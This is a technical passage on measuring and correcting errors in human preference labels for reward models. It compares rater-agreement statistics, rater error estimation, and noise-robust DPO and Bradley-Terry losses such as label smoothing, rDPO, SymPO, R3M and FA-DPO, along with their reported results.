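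Kappa's correction for chance agreement makes a large difference when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that 95% of pairs are true ties, as could happen in a game with few rewards, and that two raters each independently misjudge whether a pair is a tie 5% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of pairs, but kappa is only 0.45. If half the pairs were ties, the same error rate would give a kappa of 0.81. Researchers therefore can't assume that a lower kappa on one task means its raters were less careful.

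Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item, and different people may label different items. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs who gave the same label. If five raters split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 40%. The average of these scores replaces $p_o$, and $p_e$ becomes the sum of the squares of each label's share of the dataset. Metcalf and colleagues used this measure in their experiments with walking robots.

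### Showing the same item twice

A developer can also show a rater the same pair again later. If the rater's judgement is stable and only slips vary, the two labels agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, as for two raters with the same reading. The table shows how the three checks respond to a 10% error rate, alone and combined with a misreading that reverses 30% of pairs:

| Check | Slips only | One of two raters also misreads | Both misread in the same way |
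|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on representative gold items | 10% each | 10% and 34% | 34% each |
| Agreement between the two raters | 82% | 63% | 82% |
| Agreement of each rater with their own earlier labels | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Repeated items can thus distinguish a careless rater from a consistent one who reads the task differently. Someone who got 34% of gold items wrong through carelessness would agree with their own earlier labels only 55% of the time, while the misreading rater in the table does so 82% of the time. This test is less reliable when the options are close, because even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model and makes no careless errors would repeat their choice only 61% of the time on pairs with a reward gap of 1.

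Few researchers use this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, which found that only 56 reported using it. One of their interviewees, asked about raters checking their own earlier work, replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Checking a rater's consistency need not take many repeated items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who guesses but not to rank careful raters. A rater who matches their earlier label on 16 of 20 repeats could plausibly have an error rate of anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

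Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge pairs of answers to 720 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. Each student compared the two answers directly and, at a different time, scored the same answers one by one from 1 to 5. The students gave the same preference in both formats on 60% of items and reversed it on 12%. On the rest, one of the formats produced no preference. Two students comparing the same answers agreed about as often (59% of items) but contradicted each other more often (19%).

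Raters also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters' scores differed by at least three points, and the sets of ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. They conclude that the formats may measure different things. However, the students never repeated the task in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

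Replacing the student raters with language models of up to eight billion parameters changed the labels more than changing the format did. The researchers inferred a model's preference from how predictable each answer was to the model. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, was above 0.8 for nearly all pairs of models, compared with 0.43 for the students when they compared answers. But the models' labels correlated only moderately with the students'. A developer who judged label quality by agreement alone would have preferred the models, even if they agreed because they shared a bias.

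### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express a stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one rater scored a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

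It is less clear how common such inconsistency is. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's ratings of two similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, they found this in 19.9% of 683 pairs in their main analysis, but in 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. For PluriHarms the figure is 36%.

They then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority's verdict on harm. For each person in PluriHarms, they calculated how much the ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper describes this gap between the halves as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. But if the halves are equal in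 size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers report in their headline result that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but they give counts in the detailed analysis. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Some labels would probably change with any half of the raters, and testing randomly chosen halves would show how many.

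The measure of consistency is also questionable because prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are. A rater who scores all of them near 100 looks more consistent than one who distinguishes mild from serious cases. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing "inconsistent" raters might then remove some of the most discerning ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers can't use those traits to screen for it in advance.

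### Asking raters what they understood

Comprehension questions test a rater's understanding before or during labeling. A Hopper rater might have to say whether a robot that travels further is better than one that jumps higher. Anyone who has reversed the priorities gets this wrong immediately, though their labels on ordinary clips might look fine for a long time. The question only tests for misreadings its author thought of, and it can't detect later slips. A rater may also know the rule but still judge by whatever is most striking on the screen. Questions can also cover beliefs about the environment, as when Shaheen and colleagues asked how likely Elfie was to slip.

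Asking raters to explain their labels can reveal misreadings that nobody anticipated. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense. In one pair, a newspaper insert could cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence and as much as $5 according to the second. One person had labelled the second sentence true, giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four people, including the one who wrote it, later rejected that reason.

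In the second round, the annotators upheld 88.6% of their own 1,933 reasons. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also allows several labels per item. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once they removed the labels that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted, but that increase is partly automatic, since the filter removes unpopular labels. A rejected label can also reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake, because annotators see one another's arguments before judging their own.

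People's reasons don't always explain their choices. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants each chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified the choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Others reported no swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

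The page showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again. A developer who asks raters for their reasons while both answers are visible should get more faithful explanations, though Wu didn't test this.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

If several people label each comparison, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without any gold items. Three raters are enough in the simplest case, with two options and independent errors. For any two raters with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, twice their agreement rate minus one equals $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with Cal on 66%. Solving the three equations gives error rates of 10% for Ann and Ben and 30% for Cal, again assuming that they are usually right. With only two raters, the developer would learn the product but not which of them makes more mistakes.

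The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, does this for many raters and more than two possible labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels with three values: first better, second better or tie. They describe rater $j$ by a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater records $k$ when the true preference is $t$. Nobody knows the true preferences or the matrices, so the method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority label, and alternates between two steps:

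1. **Estimate the true preferences.** Given the current matrices, calculate how likely each answer $t$ is for comparison $i$:

$$P_i(t) = \frac{w_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} w_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label from rater $j$ and $w_t$ the estimated share of comparisons whose true answer is $t$.

2. **Estimate the raters.** Given these probabilities, recalculate how often each rater records $k$ when the answer is $t$:

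$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k}P_i(t)}{\sum_i P_i(t)},$$

where both sums run over the comparisons that rater $j$ labelled. Then set $w_t$ to the average of $P_i(t)$ over all comparisons.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. A round never makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best.

Suppose a comparison has two equally likely answers. A rater who is right 90% of the time chooses the first, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose the second. The first answer's weight is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the second's is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives the first answer an 80% chance of being right, even though two of the three raters chose the second.

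The basic method assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every comparison. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the chance of a correct label as $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is the item's easiness. As $\beta$ approaches zero, even an able rater's labels become close to random guesses.

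Both methods assume that every comparison has one true answer and that raters' errors are independent given that answer. A shared misreading violates the second assumption. If three of five Hopper raters put height first, the method is likely to treat their reading as correct and give lower reliability estimates to the two who understood the instructions. When only one rater misreads the task, the method can detect a high error rate but not its cause. The matrix records errors only in terms of "first" and "second", so if the clips appear in random order, a preference for height looks like carelessness. Repeating some comparisons would help distinguish the two, because a rater who misread the task would tend to give the same answer each time, while a careless rater's answers would vary more.

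### What labels alone cannot settle

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes a high flip rate hard to distinguish from small reward gaps. Suppose 70% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour one kind of behaviour. The earlier formula for flips gives this figure if raters never flip a label and the true reward gap is 0.85, if they flip 10% of labels and the gap is 1.10, or if they flip 30% and the gap is so large that nobody really prefers the other behaviour.

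Comparing several groups of pairs can help distinguish random flips from close calls. In the Bradley-Terry model, two successive gaps of 2 should add up to a gap of 4. With 10% of labels flipped, the gaps learned separately are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05, but the first two sum to 2.84. This test requires the Bradley-Terry formula to describe people's judgements exactly. Including pairs with an obvious winner is more robust. Mistakes on those pairs can't be due to close calls, so their rate directly estimates the flip rate ε, provided that raters understand the task.

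Even unlimited labels would not reveal what a rater wants without assumptions about the rater's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the reward behind it. The observer also needs a planner, a rule that turns the person's reward into behaviour and includes their biases and false beliefs. They prove that every reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A person who skilfully pursues a goal also behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always picks the worst means to it.

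Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the shortest program that describes them. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, are among the simplest. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and can't derive these from behaviour alone.

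Their theorems concern actions, but the same construction works for comparisons. The rater who prefers that the robot in the corridor step left may want it to reach the treasure and believe that the corridor wraps round. Or the rater may know the map and like the left wall. Both give the same labels on every pair. Extra data can separate such explanations:

| Explanations that fit the same labels | Data that help to separate them |
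|---|---|
| Frequent flips, or small reward gaps | Errors on pairs with an obvious winner |
| A careless rater, or one with a different standard | The same pairs shown again |
| A false belief, or an unusual preference | The rater's prediction of what happens next, and a new choice after seeing it |
| A misread description, or an unusual preference | The rater's own account of the task, and a new choice after a clarification |

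In the corridor, a rater most likely had a false belief if they predict that the robot will reappear on the right, then change their choice after seeing it hit the wall. A rater who predicts the collision and still prefers it has a different goal. These inferences also depend on normative assumptions, namely that people report their beliefs honestly and that better information brings their choices closer to what they want. These assumptions are mild but can fail, for example when a rater changes an answer after a clarification only to please the person who gave it.

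### When disagreement is not an error

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault to remove. Two people can read the same answer carefully, understand the question and still prefer different things. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, items had an average of about 1.8 different labels before people carefully reviewed their labels and withdrew their own mistakes, and 1.5 afterwards. The researchers deliberately chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so a typical dataset would have less variation.

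In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) statistically separate four reasons that labels vary: some items are hard, some raters are habitually stricter or less careful, any rater can have a momentary lapse, and people hold different views of the right answer. They propose a test that uses people's judgements of one another's labels. It estimates how much the chance of approval depends on the item, the label's author, the judge, and the particular pairing of author and judge. If the item matters most, raters probably share one standard and find some items hard. If certain people keep approving each other's labels and rejecting everyone else's, the dataset probably contains several standards, and a majority vote would erase some of them.

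Chew and colleagues analysed the labels from *VariErr NLI* using two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between annotators rose to 1.19. Most items that seemed to cause errors were therefore ones on which annotators stood by different answers. The estimates of variation between annotators are rough because there were only four of them.

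Whether a disagreement is an error also depends on what the task description specifies. Christiano and colleagues told Hopper raters that distance comes first, so a rater who puts height first is wrong, even if sincere. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student who valued caution over helpfulness did not misread the task. Most instructions for rating chatbots fall in between. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating items won't reveal the difference, and the researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the word. If raters interpret it differently, the developer should fix the instructions. If they agree on its meaning but value it differently, clearer instructions won't produce agreement,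 and the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should follow.

Treating every disagreement as carelessness also harms the raters. Harvey and colleagues distinguish annotators who don't follow instructions from ambiguous instructions, items that lack necessary information, and questions that depend on personal values. They cite research in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, although disagreement that widespread suggests a problem with the task. They advise finding the cause before acting, for instance by combining repeated items with agreement between raters and by letting raters say that an item can't be judged.

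To measure mistakes without erasing real differences among raters, a developer can store every rater's label under an anonymous identifier instead of keeping only the majority's choice. A label counts as a mistake if the rater withdraws it on review or if it contradicts an explicit instruction. Raters who have misread the description will usually stand by their labels, so someone who knows what the description was meant to say also has to read their reasons.

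## Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer who expects some flipped labels can change the training loss to allow for them. The four main corrections are to include the chance of a flip in the predicted probability, soften the labels, subtract the expected effect of flips from the loss, or use a loss whose minimum stays in the same place when labels are flipped. The first three need an estimate of the flip rate ε.

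For one labelled pair, let $z$ be the learned reward gap in favour of the option labelled as better. A negative $z$ means the reward model scores the other option higher. The model gives the label a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. Training on the label widens the gap with a force of $1-\sigma(z)$, here called the push. The same formulas apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

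### A random-response term in the likelihood

The oldest correction in this field is the one that Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues used, which replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $0.9\,\sigma(z)+0.05$. For a general flip rate, the loss is

$$L_{\text{flip}}(z) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)\big] = -\log\big[(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\big].$$

Suppose the model scores one clip 6 points above another and the rater's label favours the lower one. Then $z=-6$, and the model gives the label a probability of 0.25%. The ordinary loss is 6.0. The corrected loss is $-\log(0.0022+0.05)$, or about 2.95, and it can never exceed $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. The push changes far more. It is now

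$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon},$$

which falls from about 1.0 to 0.04 for this label. Where the model has no opinion, at $z=0$, the push only falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The correction therefore almost ignores labels that the model confidently contradicts and treats the rest nearly as before.

With many labels per pair, the correction also reverses the shrinking of reward gaps caused by flipped labels. The loss is lowest where $(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon$ equals the share of labels that favour the option, which happens when $z$ is the true gap. At a flip rate of 5%, ordinary training shrinks a true gap of 4 to 2.65, while the corrected loss recovers 4. If the assumed flip rate is right, the corrected loss has its minimum at the same gap as the ordinary loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because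 its average on noisy labels differs from the ordinary loss on clean ones.

However, the loss also discounts correct labels when the model is confidently wrong. At $z=-6$, it takes about 23 correct labels to move the model as much as one would under the ordinary loss. A reward model that starts without confident predictions rarely becomes confidently wrong, but one that starts with a confident error may keep that error.

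Ibarz and colleagues describe a training setup that includes this correction. Adding 5 to 10% labeling mistakes had little effect in most of their Atari games, but that result doesn't show that the ordinary loss would have worked as well.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each label with a softer one, so that a choice of the first option counts as, say, 95% first and 5% second:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z)+\varepsilon z.$$

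The second form follows from $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$, so smoothing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that grows with the gap. Eric Mitchell proposed smoothing for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is never smaller than $L_{\text{flip}}$, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

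Although the two losses are closely related, they treat a contradicted label very differently. Smoothing lowers every push by ε, so at $z=-6$ and ε = 5% the push is still 0.95. Smoothing helps with labels the model already fits. Once the model gives a label a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the push reverses, so a single label can't drive its gap beyond $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.94 at 5%. This stops a network from memorising a label with ever greater confidence.

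Smoothing also shrinks gaps that label flips have already shrunk. Flips at a rate of 5% reduce a true gap of 4 to 2.65, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it further, to 2.10.

### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

A loss can instead cancel the flips on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues devised such a loss for classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO as robust DPO (rDPO):

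$$L_{\text{unb}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

To see why it works, let $z$ be the gap in favour of the option the rater really judged better. The recorded label matches this judgement with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reverses it with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{unb}}(z)+\varepsilon L_{\text{unb}}(-z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z) = \ell(z).$$

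The terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel, which leaves the loss that the rater's true judgement would have produced. In this sense the loss is unbiased.

The unbiased loss favors a wide gap, whereas smoothing penalizes one. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the push from every label, which is 0.06 at a flip rate of 5% and 2 at a rate of 40%. Flipped labels therefore also push harder in the wrong direction, and training relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them.

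The drawback is that the loss is noisier. For a given judgement, its standard deviation across correct and flipped labels is $|z|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For a pair with a gap of 4, this is 1.5 at a flip rate of 10% and 9.8 at 40%, while the loss on a clean label is 0.02. The loss is right on average, but it takes many labels to get close to that average.

With one label per pair, the unbiased loss has no minimum. The size of its gradient with respect to the pair's reward gap never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so a network that can tell the pair apart from all others keeps widening that gap as long as training continues. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer needs a similar limit or has to stop training early.

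### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

With many labels per pair, the random-response term and the unbiased loss have the same minimum. If the share of labels favouring an option is $q$ and the developer assumes a flip rate $\hat\varepsilon$, both losses are lowest where

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{q-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the compression. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 5%, a true gap of 4 is estimated as 2.56, compared with 2.05 under the ordinary loss. Assuming too high a rate is riskier. If the true rate is 5% and the developer assumes 10%, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 2.56, and the estimate for any true gap above 2.8 grows without limit. This happens because more than 90% of the labels for such a pair favour one option, which is impossible if 10% of labels are flips.

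This second mistake occurred in the oracle-label runs of Ibarz and colleagues, where the correction assumed that 5% of labels were flipped but none were. Their training loss also penalized the square of the predicted rewards, which kept the gaps between them finite.

Chowdhury and colleagues tune the assumed flip rate. On HH-RLHF, they tried rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on test labels. But accuracy is a weak guide, since it barely depends on the size of the reward gap between the two responses.

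### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss satisfies $\ell_s(z)+\ell_s(-z)=K$ for some constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell_s(z)=\sigma(-z)$, is an example with $K=1$. If raters flip labels at rate ε, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell_s(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

Random label flips multiply the expected loss by a positive constant and add another constant. Neither constant changes which reward function has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. The ordinary loss lacks this property because $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ grows with the size of the reward gap.

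A drawback of the sigmoid loss is that the learned reward gaps no longer measure how strongly raters prefer one option. The loss keeps falling as the gap in an option's favour grows, whether 51% or 99% of labels favour that option, so the size of each gap depends on the network and the length of training. This may not matter for choosing the best of several answers, but it does for the robot that had to weigh one valuable delivery against five small tidying jobs.

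The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 5%. The last column shows the gap a model would learn with each loss from unlimited labels on one pair with a true gap of 4.

| Loss | Push at $z=-6$ | Push at $z=0$ | Push at $z=6$ | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 2.65 |
| Random-response term | 0.043 | 0.450 | 0.002 | 4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.948 | 0.450 | −0.048 | 2.10 |
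| Unbiased | 1.053 | 0.556 | 0.058 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.002 | No limit |

Only the random-response term and the sigmoid loss give less weight to a label that the model confidently contradicts. Both can therefore fail to correct the model when it is confidently wrong, and the sigmoid loss is more prone to this.

### SymPO and flips in one direction

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use symmetric losses in the DPO formula and call the result SymPO. They prove that, with unlimited data and flip rates below one half, the learned reward ranks any two answers correctly. They also prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained model to earn more true reward on average than the model it started from, though it may not be the best possible model.

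They also argue that it doesn't matter if raters flip labels more often in one direction. A reward model scores a pair by the difference between two rewards, so swapping the answers and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. A developer could swap a random half of the pairs without affecting training, and both directions would then have the same average flip rate. In the paper's example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs. Raters never flip those labels, but they flip half of the others. After the swaps, the flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, in both directions.

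Like random positions on the screen, the swaps don't help if flips depend on the answers themselves. Suppose the first answer always comes from GPT-4 and the second from the older GPT-3, and GPT-4's answer is better in 30% of pairs. Raters never flip those labels, but they flip 40% of the others in GPT-4's favour. The average flip rate is only 28%, yet 58% of the labels favour GPT-4. A reward model could then learn to reward GPT-4's style, even with a symmetric loss. Nishimori and colleagues describe a rater who always prefers GPT-4. When GPT-4's answer is worse, that rater's flip rate is 100%, well above the limit of one half in their proofs.

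In their 2025 preprint, Nishimori and colleagues ran experiments with labels flipped at random. They first trained small networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. The networks made 100 passes over the data, which gave them ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels. At a flip rate of 30%, networks trained with the ordinary loss ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 80.9% for the sigmoid loss.

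They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for one pass on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answer more helpful than a reference answer. ROPO is an earlier method, and the experiment used only its loss, a mix of the ordinary and sigmoid losses.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
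|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did best at 40% flips. On UltraFeedback, it led DPO by 5.2 points, but it already led by three points without added flips. That three-point lead may come from mistakes in the original labels or from a benefit unrelated to noise. The results are averages over ten random seeds for generating answers, which don't capture the variation between training runs. The published abstract describes the performance only as "competitive or higher" than that of existing robust methods when noise is high.

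### Conflicting results for the unbiased loss

The unbiased loss did no better than DPO in this comparison, although the researchers gave it the exact flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues had found a large benefit when they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the unbiased loss, which was as high as with clean labels. When they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the average reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

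The conflict likely arises because random flips mostly preserve the order of the options, so the unbiased loss mainly corrects the size of the gaps between them. Wider gaps move the trained model further from its starting point. This helps when the goal is to sound as positive as possible, but it doesn't necessarily improve a chatbot's answers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the flip rate during training instead of fixing it in advance. Their loss has the same minimum as the random-response term, and it can also use a separate rate for each rater. They tested a version with a single rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. After adjustment for answer length, the win rates were:

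| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DPO) | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Random-response term with a learned rate | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The seven-point gain for Mistral-7B depends on tuning. It came from an initial estimate that 10% of labels were flipped. With initial estimates of 1%, 25% or 45%, the win rate was only about 31%. Cao and colleagues used their best setting for the main results, so a developer who can't tune as carefully should expect a smaller gain.

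### Treating wrong labels as outliers

A single flip rate can't describe mistakes that are concentrated on certain pairs. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label an adjustment of its own. Their method, R3M, predicts label $i$ with probability $\sigma(z_i+\delta_i)$, where the offset $\delta_i$ can explain away a label that the rewards don't fit. To prevent the offsets from explaining everything, the loss adds a penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$. For a given reward model, the best offset is

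$$\delta_i=\max\Big(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-z_i,\;0\Big).$$

The offset is zero if the model already gives the label a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. Otherwise, the offset raises the probability to exactly $1-\lambda$, and the push becomes $\lambda$. R3M is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with the push capped at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a label at $z=-6$ has a push of 0.1, the same as a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.5.

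Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be as accurate as with clean data if only a few labels are wrong. The theorem sets λ to $1/n$ in a loss that averages over $n$ labels. The penalty on any nonzero offset is then larger than the resulting reduction in the rest of the loss, so every offset is zero and the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The theorem shows that ordinary training tolerates a few bounded outliers, but the evidence for using offsets comes from experiments.

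The researchers trained three simulated robots with three kinds of faulty label, each at three strengths. R3M achieved higher returns than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation over ten seeds. The largest gain was for Hopper with very inconsistent raters, where R3M raised the return from 0.36 to 0.65 of that achieved by training on the true reward. The hardest test reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences. With a quarter of all labels reversed in this way, ordinary training reached 0.08 to 0.21 of the true-reward return, depending on the robot, and R3M reached only 0.16 to 0.26.

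For Llama-2 7B, R3M raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1% on summaries, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. It gave non-zero offsets to 1.2% of dialogue labels and 10.8% of summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the summary data may contain more mistakes. But an offset is non-zero whenever the model gives a label a probability below $1-\lambda$, which also happens when the two responses are similarly good, so these shares don't measure error rates.

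### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip probability for each pair from its features. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss $L_{\text{flip}}$ with ε replaced by

$$\varepsilon_x=\sigma\big(\langle\omega,h(x)\rangle+\omega_0\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ lists features of the pair $x$, and training adjusts the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and learned rewards. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between the flip model and the language model. A label with an estimated flip probability of one half has no effect, and a label with a higher flip probability counts as evidence for the option it marks as worse.

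To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a random rule from such features and reversed every label for which the rule gave a score above 0.8. They adjusted the rule so that it reversed a chosen share of labels. FA-DPO could use only the length features in these tests, so that its flip model would not match the rule exactly. The table shows the share of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B ranked correctly:

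| Labels reversed | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

On HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is easy to recognise, DPO's accuracy fell almost exactly in line with the share of labels that had not been reversed, which suggests that it learned the reversals as part of the task. FA-DPO recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, it was also more accurate than DPO on Llama-3.1-8B (78.9% against 65.0%) and Mistral-7B (78.5% against 62.1%). Its win rates in generated text improved less consistently. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, they were at most 3.3 points above those of the best alternative.

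The test suits the method well, because the reversals follow a simple rule and most labels are correct. Real raters who favour longer answers would instead go wrong only when the shorter answer is better. FA-DPO can't represent this bias, because its features contain only the absolute difference in length, which is the same whether the better answer is the shorter or the longer one.

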